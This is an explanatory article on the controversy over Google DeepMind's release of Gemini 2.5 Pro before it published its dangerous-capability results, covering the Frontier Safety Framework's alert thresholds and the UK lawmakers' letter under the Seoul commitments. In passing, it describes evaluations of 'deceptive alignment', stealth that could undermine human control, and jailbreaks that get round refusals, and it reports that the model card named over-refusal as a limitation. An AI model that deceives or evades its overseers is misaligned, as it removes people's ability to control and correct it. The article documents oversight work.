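# Disputes over Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 releases and its early-warning alert thresholds

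## Background: Google's safety framework and the two complaints

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, and Gemini is its main family of AI models. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the Gemini 3 series as multimodal reasoning models, which means they handle more than text and work through a problem before answering. Gemini models also answer questions in Google Search and write advertising copy, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous* (2026).

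On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public. About five weeks later it published the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. They showed that the model had reached an "alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks, which Google had set below the level it considers dangerous. These events led to two complaints, one about the delay and the other about what Google owed the public once a model had reached an alert threshold.

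The dispute involves several kinds of document. In a model card, a developer describes a model, its tests and its known limits. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists one for nearly every Gemini model. A technical report is longer and closer to an academic paper. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one technical report per model family, with the next due after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google has since added other formats. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks separately from the model card, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on misuse, loss of control and testing by outsiders. News coverage tends to conflate these documents. Fortune (2025), for example, used "safety research report", "system card" and "model card" interchangeably, so a charge that "the safety report"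 was late is hard to assess without knowing which document the critic means.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) also tests frontier models, the most capable ones of their day. Testers like these offer a check on results that a company otherwise produces, interprets and publishes alone.

### How the framework works

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's published protocol for detecting and managing severe risks from its most capable models. Google adopted it voluntarily in May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that these risks were beyond the reach of present-day models. Other companies have similar documents. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Google thanked it for advice on the first version of the framework. In *Common Elements of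 Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counts twelve developers with such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. All twelve policies name capabilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards.

Google defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as a level at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if no safeguards were applied. To set one, its researchers identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need. In version 3.1 of the framework, a model reaches the CCL for cyberattacks if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The more concrete counterpart in version 1.0 was a model that enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as ones that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

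A CCL describes what a model could do without its safeguards. Google may therefore release a model that has reached a CCL if it first reduces the risk enough.

Google runs early-warning evaluations, which are tests for dangerous capabilities that show how close a model is to a critical capability level (CCL). Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company fully assesses a new frontier model before first deploying it externally. It may skip this for low-risk deployments, such as access for a small number of trusted testers, if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. A later version needs a new assessment only if it is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier judgement that the model's risks were acceptable. The testers try to give the model suitable tools and computing power, since its eventual users will probably do the same.

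Google sets an alert threshold below each CCL as a safety margin, because a model may improve considerably between assessments. A model that reaches the threshold may reach the CCL before the next full assessment, but it has not necessarily done so already. Most of the argument about safeguards concerns this difference between reaching the threshold and reaching the CCL.

After an alert, Google looks more closely at how near the model is to the CCL and what risk it poses, then draws up and applies a response plan. The plan may draw on two sorts of safeguard:

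- Security mitigations keep a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, from being stolen or altered. Anyone who has the weights can remove the protections built into the model. For the CCLs on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which starts from a scale by the research organisation RAND and adds defences against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states.
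- Deployment mitigations limit misuse of a model that is already in service. Google's examples include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, suspending accounts, verifying users, and finding and patching "jailbreaks", the tricks by which people get round a model's refusals.

The last step before release is a review. If a model has reached a CCL for misuse, Google prepares a safety case, a reviewable argument that the risks tied to that CCL have been reduced to an acceptable level. Under the procedure introduced with version 2.0 and described in Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a corporate governance body within Google reviews the case, and general release follows only if that body approves it. Under version 3.1, its members can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google means to release the model, how often people have attempted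 similar misuse, and whether a rival's public model already offers the same capability with weaker protection. If a rival's model does, one more such model may add little risk.

Under Google's framework, reaching an alert threshold leads to a response plan, while reaching a critical capability level (CCL) calls for a safety case. Google and its critics can interpret the framework differently when a model has passed the alert threshold but not the CCL.

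### The risk areas

Version 1.0 covered four areas: autonomy (a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself), biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development. Google has since rearranged the list, and Version 3.1 has three areas of misuse and one that combines AI research with loss of control.

The first kind of misuse is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, where the CCL concerns uplift for people with low to medium resources. The second is cyberattacks. The third is harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented this category as new in version 3.0, and Google still labels its manipulation CCL exploratory.

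The remaining area covers machine learning research and development together with misalignment, the danger that a model acts against the intentions of the people in charge. Google has two CCLs for this area. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate, and the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The worry is that AI could develop faster than society can manage, even if nobody uses the model as a weapon.

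Version 3.1 also added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower levels for risks of significant but not severe harm. One is for CBRN threats, and the other is for a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

### Framework versions and Gemini releases

The table lists the four versions of the framework alongside the main Gemini releases from 2.5 Pro onward. It leaves out the audio, image and "Lite" models. For the models from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the date is when the model card was published or last updated, which may be later than the release.

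| Date | Framework | Gemini model |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Version 1.0 | |
| 4 February 2025 | Version 2.0 | |
| 25 March 2025 | | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first public release |
| 1 August 2025 | | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| 22 September 2025 | Version 3.0 | |
| 18 November 2025 | | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 17 December 2025 | | Gemini 3 Flash |
| 19 February 2026 | | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 17 April 2026 | Version 3.1 | |
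| 19 May 2026 | | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 21 July 2026 | | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| 13 August 2026 | | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| 2 September 2026 | | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 30 September 2026 | | Gemini 4 Argon, announced with restricted access |
| 13 October 2026 | | Gemini 4 Argon, general release |
| 28 October 2026 | | Gemini 4 Carbon, announced |
| 10 November 2026 | | Gemini 4 Carbon, general release |
| 12 November 2026 | | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
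| 18 November 2026 | | Gemini 4 Neon |

Google handled the launch of Gemini 4 Argon differently from that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It withheld the model from the public at first, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two weeks later it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Koray Kavukcuoglu announced for the company in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In November 2026 he also announced the models that followed, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

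Version 3.1 was still the newest edition of the framework when Rijo wrote about it on 23 September 2026. The October safety report on Argon is also consistent with that version, since Google assessed the model against both TCLs and CCLs.

### The two complaints

The complaint about timing is that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before publishing its findings on the model's dangers. On 9 April 2025 Fortune reported that critics believed this broke promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Sixty UK lawmakers later made a similar charge under the Seoul commitments, the voluntary safety pledges that Google and other companies signed at that summit. By then the quality of the documents was also in dispute. When Google published a first model card, Fortune quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome".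 A Google spokesperson said that a fuller safety report would come "once per model family", which raised the worry that Google might never publish separate results for specialised versions of a model.

The complaint about safeguards is that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later models that also reached alert thresholds, without the protections that an alert should bring. Its best support is in version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, where the company wrote that it would "put on hold" further deployment or development if a model reached the thresholds before suitable safeguards were ready. But the same sentence allowed Google to take other measures instead, such as more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached a CCL without proper security and that no model at a CCL was deployed without proper safeguards. The argument on Google's side is that an alert is an early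 warning about a level the model may not have reached, and that the company owes a response plan suited to the case. If that is right, releasing a model after an alert does not in itself break a promise.

These complaints allege different kinds of breach. A company commits a procedural breach when it skips a promised step, such as a report or a review. For example, it might promise to publish its test results on the day of release, test a model properly, find nothing dangerous, and publish a month late. The delay doesn't make the model more dangerous, but the company has broken its promise. A company commits a substantive breach when it releases a model without the safeguards its capabilities require. If tests showed that a model could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, releasing it to everyone without filters or monitoring would be a substantive breach, even if the company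 published a complete report the same day.

A procedural breach is much easier to establish than a substantive one, since it takes little more than the text of the promise and a few dates. To show a substantive breach, a critic must know what the model can do, which safeguards it had on release and how much protection those abilities require. Most of that information comes from the developer. A late report is therefore a problem even if the model turns out to be safe. In the weeks after 25 March 2025, the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, but outsiders had no published results from Google's dangerous-capability tests to help them judge whether its safeguards were enough.

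## When Gemini 2.5 Pro was released and when its safety findings appeared

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in three stages between March and June 2025. Over the same months it published a model card, revised it at least twice and issued a technical report. The table lists the access dates alongside the documentation dates and counts the days from 25 March. Most of the access dates come from Google's release log for developers.

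| Date (2025) | Day | Who could use the model | What Google published or said about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Developers and paying app subscribers ("experimental" version) | Nothing |
| 29 March | 4 | Free app users as well | Nothing |
| 3 April | 9 | | An explanation that an experimental release has no model card |
| 4 April | 10 | Paying developers, with much higher limits ("preview" version) | Nothing |
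| 16 April | 22 | | Model card without dangerous-capability results |
| 28 April | 34 | | Updated card with dangerous-capability results and the cyber alert |
| 6 May | 42 | New preview version replaces the old one | |
| 9 May | 45 | | Card updated for the new version |
| 5 June | 72 | Another preview version | |
| 17 June | 84 | Stable version, for general use | Technical report |

### From the launch to the technical report

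In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced the experimental version as Google's most intelligent model. Developers could use it through Google AI Studio, a web tool for trying out models and building with them. In the Gemini chatbot app, it was at first limited to paid subscribers ($19.99 a month in the United States). Four days later, on 29 March, Google began giving free users access too, according to 9to5Google's *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users*.

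Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without safety documentation. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that model cards and more safety information were "forthcoming", as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The next day Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the documentation was missing because the company considered the model an "experimental" release. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, the activist group that later published the lawmakers' letter, includes this exchange in its timeline.

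One day after giving that explanation, Google began charging for the model. Until then, developers could send it 25 requests a day, at no more than five a minute. Paying customers could now send up to 2,000 a minute with no daily limit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025). Ordinary prompts were priced at $1.25 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, according to the blogger Willison's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview pricing*. (A token is about four characters of text.) The free experimental version stayed online with its lower limits, according to Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

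PauseAI dates this paid preview to 16 April, the day Google published the model card, in which case the preview would have had a card from the start. Google's log dates it to 4 April. The log is the better source for a product launch, and if it is right, Google sold access to the model for twelve days without a card.

The model card appeared 22 days after the launch. The first results on dangerous capabilities followed in the 28 April update, 34 days after launch. On 6 May Google released a new preview version and automatically redirected requests for the old one to it, and on 9 May it revised the card to cover the new version. Google released the stable version on 17 June. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model family, has the same date, so Google kept its April promise to publish that report once the series became generally available.

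### What changed between the April cards

The card of 16 April had seven numbered pages, or six by Fortune's count. Google listed evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework among the kinds of test it had used but gave no results from them. The card did not mention an alert threshold or outside testers. Its safety figures compared the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro on five automated measures, such as how often the model broke Google's content policies and how polite its refusals were. The main safety limitations Google named were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy" when it did so.

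A reader could not tell from this card whether Google had found the model harmless or alarming. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that he singled out the lack of results from "red-teaming", in which testers try to trick a model into dangerous answers such as instructions for a bioweapon. A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate".

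Google promised at the top of its 16 April model card to publish separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations at regular intervals, "including one coming soon". Twelve days later it put the results in the card itself. By the 9 May edition, the card had grown to 17 pages and Google had removed the promise of a separate report from the opening note.

The new part of the card covered CBRN threats, cyberattacks, machine learning research, and "deceptive alignment", the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control. Google reported that the model had reached no critical capability level (CCL) in any of these areas, although its answer for one of the two AI research levels was "Likely no" because it had no dedicated test. However, the model had reached the alert threshold for "Cyber Uplift Level 1". A model reaches that CCL if its help cuts the overall cost of high-impact cyberattacks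 by a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI tools of 2024. Google thought a revision in the following months might reach the CCL itself, and was putting in place a response plan with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

The passage on known safety limitations hardly changed. In the May edition, Google still named over-refusal and tone as the main limitations, one page before the part on the cyber alert. The passage doesn't contradict the alert because it concerns everyday content policies, but a reader who stopped there would have missed the most serious finding in the document.

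PauseAI also dates Google's first mention of outside testers to the 28 April update. Google wrote that it evaluates CBRN risks both internally and "via third party external testers", but it did not name the testers and reported only its internal results. Google's own specialists asked the model open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics and left chemical ones to the outside testers. Its published evidence on chemical weapons therefore came from multiple-choice questions and did not include results from the more searching open-ended test.

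In August a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. By then it was also known that UK AISI had not had access to the model before its release. Neither April model card would have let a reader tell whether outside testing took place before or after launch.

Some of Google's figures for the same March version of the model also changed between 16 April and 9 May. The table below compares the two sets, all given as percentage-point changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro. A decrease is an improvement in the first three rows, and an increase is an improvement in the last two.

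| Measure | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, text | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Policy violations, several languages | −2.1 | −2.14 |
| Policy violations, images | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6 | +4.3 |

Google said it had computed the May figures with new and improved evaluations. In the same edition, it corrected its results on AI research and replaced its deceptive alignment results with results from newer tests. The May card is therefore not an exact record of what the public could read on 28 April, though Google marked most of its additions about the new preview version as updates. The revisions also lend some support to the sensible part of the "experimental" defence, that documentation of an unfinished product is provisional.

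### What counts as a release

Google labels its models experimental, preview or stable. It releases experimental models to gather feedback and may replace them with others without notice. A preview model may also be unsuitable for "production use", meaning use in a product that customers rely on, but Google may charge for it. Google's *Gemini models*, a documentation page from later in 2025, defines these two labels. Google supports stable models for production use, according to its *Model versions and lifecycle*, and calls the launch of a stable version "general availability".

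A business can use these labels to judge how far to depend on a model, but they don't show who has access to it. Just before the Gemini 2.5 launch, Google's documentation described experimental models as both "not for production use" and "available for all users". The same documentation shows that Google limited experimental image and speech generation in an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to approved users on an early-access list. It made no such list for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The latest AI news we announced in March*, Google's monthly review, advertised the experimental model as available to all Gemini users.

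Version 2.0 of the framework, in force at the launch, requires the safety-case review to come before "general availability deployment". In a footnote, Google limited that phrase to public deployment intended for production use, with no significant restrictions on users or uses.

The experimental version fell outside this definition at launch. It was public, but Google advised against production use and limited both the app and the developer service. After 29 March the restriction on app users was gone, but developers were still capped at 25 requests a day. That cap limited anyone who wanted to automate cyberattacks in bulk, but it mattered much less for a person asking a chatbot for advice.

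It is harder to say whether the paid preview counted as general availability. Its label implied that it might not suit production use, but Kavukcuoglu had written at the launch that Google would introduce prices so that people could use the model "for scaled production use", which is close to the footnote's wording. The preview allowed 2,000 requests a minute, so it is hard to identify any significant restriction. VentureBeat described it as the first experimental Google model to come with billing and higher limits. Based on purpose and access, there is a decent case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was generally available from 4 April, although Google did not label it that way until 17 June.

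The safety-case rule did not apply this time, because it covers models that have reached a CCL and Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not. Under the same wording, however, Google could have offered a model that had reached a CCL to anyone with an account for 84 days before the review was due, as long as it kept the label "preview". Other parts of version 2.0 would still have called for safeguards, and a response plan could have put deployment on hold, but the formal approval would have come last.

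### How far the "experimental" defence goes

The defence can excuse rough figures and the wait for a full technical report. Google may replace an unfinished model within weeks, as it did with the first preview version on 6 May, so a long report on such a model would be of limited use. The defence also explains why Google did not treat March as the time to meet any requirements that its own rules tie to general availability.

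The "experimental" label cannot excuse silence about dangerous capabilities, because the risk of misuse depends on what a model can do and who can reach it. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack does not need a supported version with a retirement date. The model also stayed the same when its label changed. Google titled the April card "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" but ran its benchmarks on the experimental version, and in May it renamed the model in those results "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) covers a letter from sixty lawmakers who objected to this model's release. For their purpose, it is natural to count from the day the public got access. Whether the promises Google signed use "release" in that sense is a separate question that depends on their wording.

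The defence soon failed even on its own terms. From 4 April, Google was selling the model as a preview, still without a model card. Google then published the card while the model was still a preview, so it evidently did not think that documentation had to wait for general availability.

Google's later practice supports the same conclusion. It launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025, and Willison linked to the model card in a post that day. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google promised more essential information than earlier cards had given. It shut down the preview on 9 March 2026 in favour of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its log has no entry for a stable version of Gemini 3 Pro. If Google had applied its April 2025 reasoning to previews, it could have released and withdrawn one of its leading models without publishing a card.

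### Testing, assessment and publication

A developer tests a model by running evaluations, then assesses it by comparing the results with its own thresholds, judging the risk and deciding what to do. Publishing the findings is a separate step. Coverage often conflated these steps. A headline about a "missing safety report", for example, can lead readers to think that nobody had run the tests. PauseAI similarly conflates assessment with publication when it treats late publication as a breach of the spirit of a pledge to *assess* risks before deployment.

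There is good evidence that Google did some testing before 25 March. The spokesperson's statement of 2 April, which Nolan and Kahn quoted, named development evaluations, which track a model through training, and assurance evaluations, which staff outside the development team carry out. The statement did not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, although the word "including" meant that its list may have been incomplete. Google went further in the card of 16 April, writing that evaluations were "held prior to release" and listing those under the Frontier Safety Framework among them.

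The model card's original wording is the best evidence that the dangerous-capability tests came before the launch, but it is weaker than it looks. By 9 May, Google had rewritten the passage, removing the words "prior to release" and moving the framework tests from the list into a separate sentence. The change may be innocent, because the card now covered a second version of the model and had a whole part on those tests. Google did not date the tests in either card.

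Google also did some assessment before release. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed the assurance results and made the release decisions. For the severe risks, Google instead cited its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, which had indicated that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. The reasoning is that if a model stays below an alert threshold, its successors should stay below the corresponding CCL until the next regular round of tests.

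On that reasoning, Google could have launched Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had finished testing the model itself. Version 2.0 of the framework did not clearly forbid this. It committed Google to regularly evaluating its most powerful models, and any that might show an exceptional jump in capability, but set no deadline tied to release. Version 3.1 describes a full assessment before first external deployment, which is a firmer commitment.

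Bankston offered two explanations for the missing results in April. Google might not have finished its tests, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all users. According to Kahn and Nolan, he thought the thin model card suggested that testing was still incomplete three weeks after the launch. A withholding policy fits the facts poorly, since free users of the app had the model from 29 March and Google published the results while the model was still a preview. Unfinished testing fits better, as does a third possibility, that Google had the results by March but was slow to write them up or clear them for publication.

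Knowing when Google learned of the cyber alert would help to settle this, but neither card gives the date. If Google knew by 25 March, it released the model and withheld the finding for five weeks, which would be a failure of disclosure. If it found out later, the public had the model before Google knew that the model had reached the threshold, which would be a weakness in the timing of the tests. Criticism that mentions only the late report does not distinguish between these problems.

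Google can prepare results for publication in less than five weeks. When it replaced the preview on 6 May, it repeated some of the cyber tests on the new version, found that this version was also below the CCL, and added the result to the model card three days later. This was a much smaller job, though, because Google relied on its results from the March version for the other areas.

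## The UK lawmakers' letter and whether Google broke its pledges

On 29 August 2025 sixty UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments in how it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The activist group PauseAI UK organised and published their open letter to Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The lawmakers and the press both paraphrased the commitments loosely, and the exact wording supports some of the accusations much better than others.

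### The letter and Google's reply

PauseAI had campaigned over the model since at least June. Its earlier web page, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, made much the same charges as the letter and advertised a protest for 30 June, which PauseAI expected to be its biggest so far. Its volunteers also emailed their MPs to ask them to sign the letter. TIME reported 60 signatories when the letter came out, and PauseAI now lists 63 under its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). They belong to more than ten parties. Only 14 are MPs, while 22 are peers or bishops and 27 are members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The better-known signatories include Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner.

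The signatories wrote that Google had released the model "without the transparency required by paragraph VIII" of the commitments. They said that Google published no safety report at launch, that the model card that followed was "minimal", with no substantive detail on outside testing, and that Google would not tell journalists whether UK AISI had taken part. They also rejected the explanation that the release was only "experimental". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared it to a carmaker asking the public for feedback on what happens when the brakes fail.

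They asked Google to:

- define "deployment" so that it covers any model the public can use;
- publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
- state for each release which government agencies and independent parties tested the model, and exactly when.

The letter says a "minimal" card appeared "a month later", which fits the update of 28 April better than the original card of 16 April. It doesn't mention that this update contained results for four areas of severe risk, or that Google had already followed it with a technical report in June. The signatories' narrower point, that these documents contained little about outside testers, was correct.

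A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google also disclosed that the outside testers included Dreadnode, Vaultis and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, and that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. Google had not given reporters these facts in April.

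The spokesperson described all these checks as part of Google's "development process". For UK AISI's check, this is true only if Google was still developing the model after releasing it to the public, so the claim relies again on the "experimental" defence.

### What Google had promised

The Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, which announced that 16 companies had signed the commitments. TIME and Nolan both incorrectly date the summit to February 2024. The text of the commitments is on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page, and AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has a plain-text copy.

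Google and several other companies had made an earlier promise to the US government in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text, and the table shows the relevant passages.

| Pledge | What Google agreed to do | Time limit in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, commitment I | "Assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems", and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Before deployment, as well as at other stages |
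| Seoul, commitment VII | Provide "public transparency" on how it carries out commitments I to VI, with exceptions for added risk and sensitive commercial information | None |
| Seoul, commitment VIII | "Explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks | None |
| Seoul, opening text | "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | None |
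| White House, commitment 6 | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", including safety evaluations | None |

The Seoul clause on public reporting is a short version of the White House pledge. It appears in a list of "current best practices" that follows the eight White House commitments in the same order. TIME and Nolan both wrote that the signatories had promised to "publicly report" risk assessments as well as capabilities, but the Seoul clause does not mention risk assessments. Any duty to publish them has to come from commitment VII, which has exceptions, or from the White House pledge, which is more explicit.

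Commitment I is the only one with a deadline, and it covers assessing risks, while most of the letter's complaints are about publishing. Showing that Google broke commitment I therefore requires evidence about its tests. Because the other commitments have no deadline, showing that Google broke one of them requires an argument about how long a company may reasonably take to meet it.

### Whether Google assessed the risks before release

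Commitment I covers only "frontier AI", which the signatories to the Seoul text defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Google would have struggled to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell outside this definition, because it had announced that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". OpenAI did make that argument about GPT-4.1 earlier in 2025. As Nolan noted, it declined to publish a safety report for the model, saying it was "not a frontier model".

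The next premise is that Google deployed the model on 25 March. The Seoul text does not define deployment, so the ordinary meaning applies, and the lawmakers had the stronger argument. Within four days of launch, anyone with a free account could use the model. A company might reasonably call that an early or provisional deployment, but it is hard to see how it was not a deployment.

The charge rests on the doubtful premise that Google had not assessed the risks by then. Google had run some tests and held an internal review, and for the severe risks it relied on its tests of Gemini 2.0. Critics can object that under commitment I an assessment "should consider model capabilities", which most naturally means those of the model in question. But the companies left themselves a lot of freedom over method, so even a weak assessment counts.

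In its briefing, PauseAI concluded that Google had violated the "spirit" of commitment I, but did not allege a plain breach. Its reasons were that Google's first safety report came almost a month after public access and did not mention outside testing. Both reasons concern what Google published and when, and do not establish that the assessment was unfinished in March.

The lawmakers also summarised commitment I as a promise of safety tests with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate". Under the original wording, which is slightly weaker, companies "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", with independent evaluators and home governments listed as examples of who might carry them out. A company could fairly skip outside testing for a minor update, but that is much harder to justify for a model that Google introduced as its most intelligent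 yet. If no outsider tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March, Google fell short of what a fair reader would expect from the commitment, although "should" and "as appropriate" make it difficult to call this a broken promise.

### What UK AISI's late access proves

UK AISI had no clear right to see the model first. The Seoul text refers to a company's "home government", defined as the government of the country where the organisation is headquartered. Google is headquartered in California and Google DeepMind in London. The commitments name the signatory as "Google", while the press release names it as "Google / Google DeepMind". If the signatory is Google, its home government is the US government, and UK AISI is one outside evaluator among many.

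British ministers don't claim such a right either. In October 2025 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that UK AISI tests models before and after deployment, in voluntary collaboration with developers. Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary questions, includes his answer in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The late access still matters because early testing is a large part of the institute's purpose. Another minister, Baroness Lloyd, said in November 2025 that its findings lead to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment", according to Parallel Parliament. Findings that come after release can improve the next version, but people are already using the current one. Google had also chosen to work with the institute. Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's most capable model on 25 March, and in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*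 (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the company said it had partnered with UK AISI since November 2023 to test its "most capable models".

Some defenders of the letter argued that if Google had not given even UK AISI early access, it had almost certainly given none to anyone else. That doesn't follow, because Google may be able to arrange testing faster with a commercial evaluator under contract than with a government body, and it may use different testers for different risks. TIME reported when UK AISI got the model relative to the launch but gave no dates for Apollo Research, Dreadnode or Vaultis.

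Other evidence somewhat supports the critics. Google first mentioned outside testers in the update of 28 April, and it did not say when they had started. If they had examined the model before launch, Google could easily have answered the criticism by saying so to the reporters who asked in April.

In November, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, published Google's answers to a survey. Google wrote that one outside evaluator had continuous "pre-deployment" access for three to five weeks. The deepest access it had given anyone was to the 6 May preview version, with safety filters switched off. Testers could send that version questions and read its answers but could not examine its inner workings.

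If the three to five weeks of access were to the 6 May version and ended with its release, testing began between 1 and 15 April, when the public already had the March version. "Pre-deployment" would then mean before the release of an update. But Google did not say which version the three to five weeks applied to, so an earlier test remains possible. It seems more likely than not that no outsider tested the model in depth before 25 March, though UK AISI's late access is only a small part of the reason to think so.

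The survey answers also show how much control Google kept over outside testing. The evaluators chose their own methods and Google paid them for their time, but Google's staff then reviewed the model's outputs, rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Outside testing before launch is a stronger check if the testers can also publish their results.

### Whether Google explained the role of outsiders

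The lawmakers based their letter on commitment VIII, the strongest grounds they had. PauseAI says Google "explicitly" violated it by not stating whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked directly.

That description was accurate for five months. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's questions about UK AISI. The updated card mentioned only "third party external testers", and PauseAI found no testers' names and no mention of governments in the technical reports that followed. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Google's report and survey answers, Google described the testers as including civil society and commercial organisations. This wording gave readers no reason to think a government institute was among them. Google confirmed UK AISI's role to TIME on the day of the letter, 157 days after the launch.

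Google could argue that its pledges did not require it to publish a list of testers for each model. Commitment VIII covers "the process of assessing the risks", which a company might explain once for all its models. It sits under a heading about making companies' "approaches" to safety transparent, and the UK government's press release likewise described a promise of "public transparency on their approaches to frontier AI safety". On this reading, the lawmakers' request for names and exact dates goes beyond what Google signed.

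This defence works for the names. It works less well for governments, which commitment VIII lists first among its examples of outside actors. Because the commitment includes the words "if at all", a company must also be open about outsiders who are not involved. When Fortune asked in April, Google could have met the commitment by saying that UK AISI had not tested the model before launch. That answer would not have revealed trade secrets or helped an attacker, so the exceptions in commitment VII would not have covered Google's silence.

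Companies may change their approach under the Seoul text, but they must then "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". If Google had decided not to report any outside testing for experimental releases, it should have announced this. It explained the missing documentation only after journalists had noticed it was missing.

On any fair reading, Google did not keep commitment VIII for Gemini 2.5 Pro between April and August 2025. The breach was procedural, and Google partly repaired it through a spokesperson's reply to a magazine rather than a document of its own. PauseAI's word "explicitly" is a little strong, though, because the commitment has no deadline and no stated level of detail.

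### Whether a late report breaks a promise without a deadline

The letter also drew criticism from people who follow AI safety closely. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, wrote in an online discussion that Google had not necessarily broken a commitment, because it had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities but not necessarily at the time of public release. He made the same point about the White House pledge.

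He was right about the wording of both clauses. One reply was that a promise to inform the public is naturally a promise to do so in time, meaning when the model becomes available. If a company knows people will understand its words this way, it cannot later rely on the literal meaning. Another participant agreed that a company that meant "within two months of release" should have written that.

The White House text gives this reply some support. According to its introduction, companies have a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and this duty includes publishing the results of risk assessments. That suggests a report at or before launch. However, the passage comes before the list of commitments, so it is better evidence of the pledge's purpose than of what Google agreed to do.

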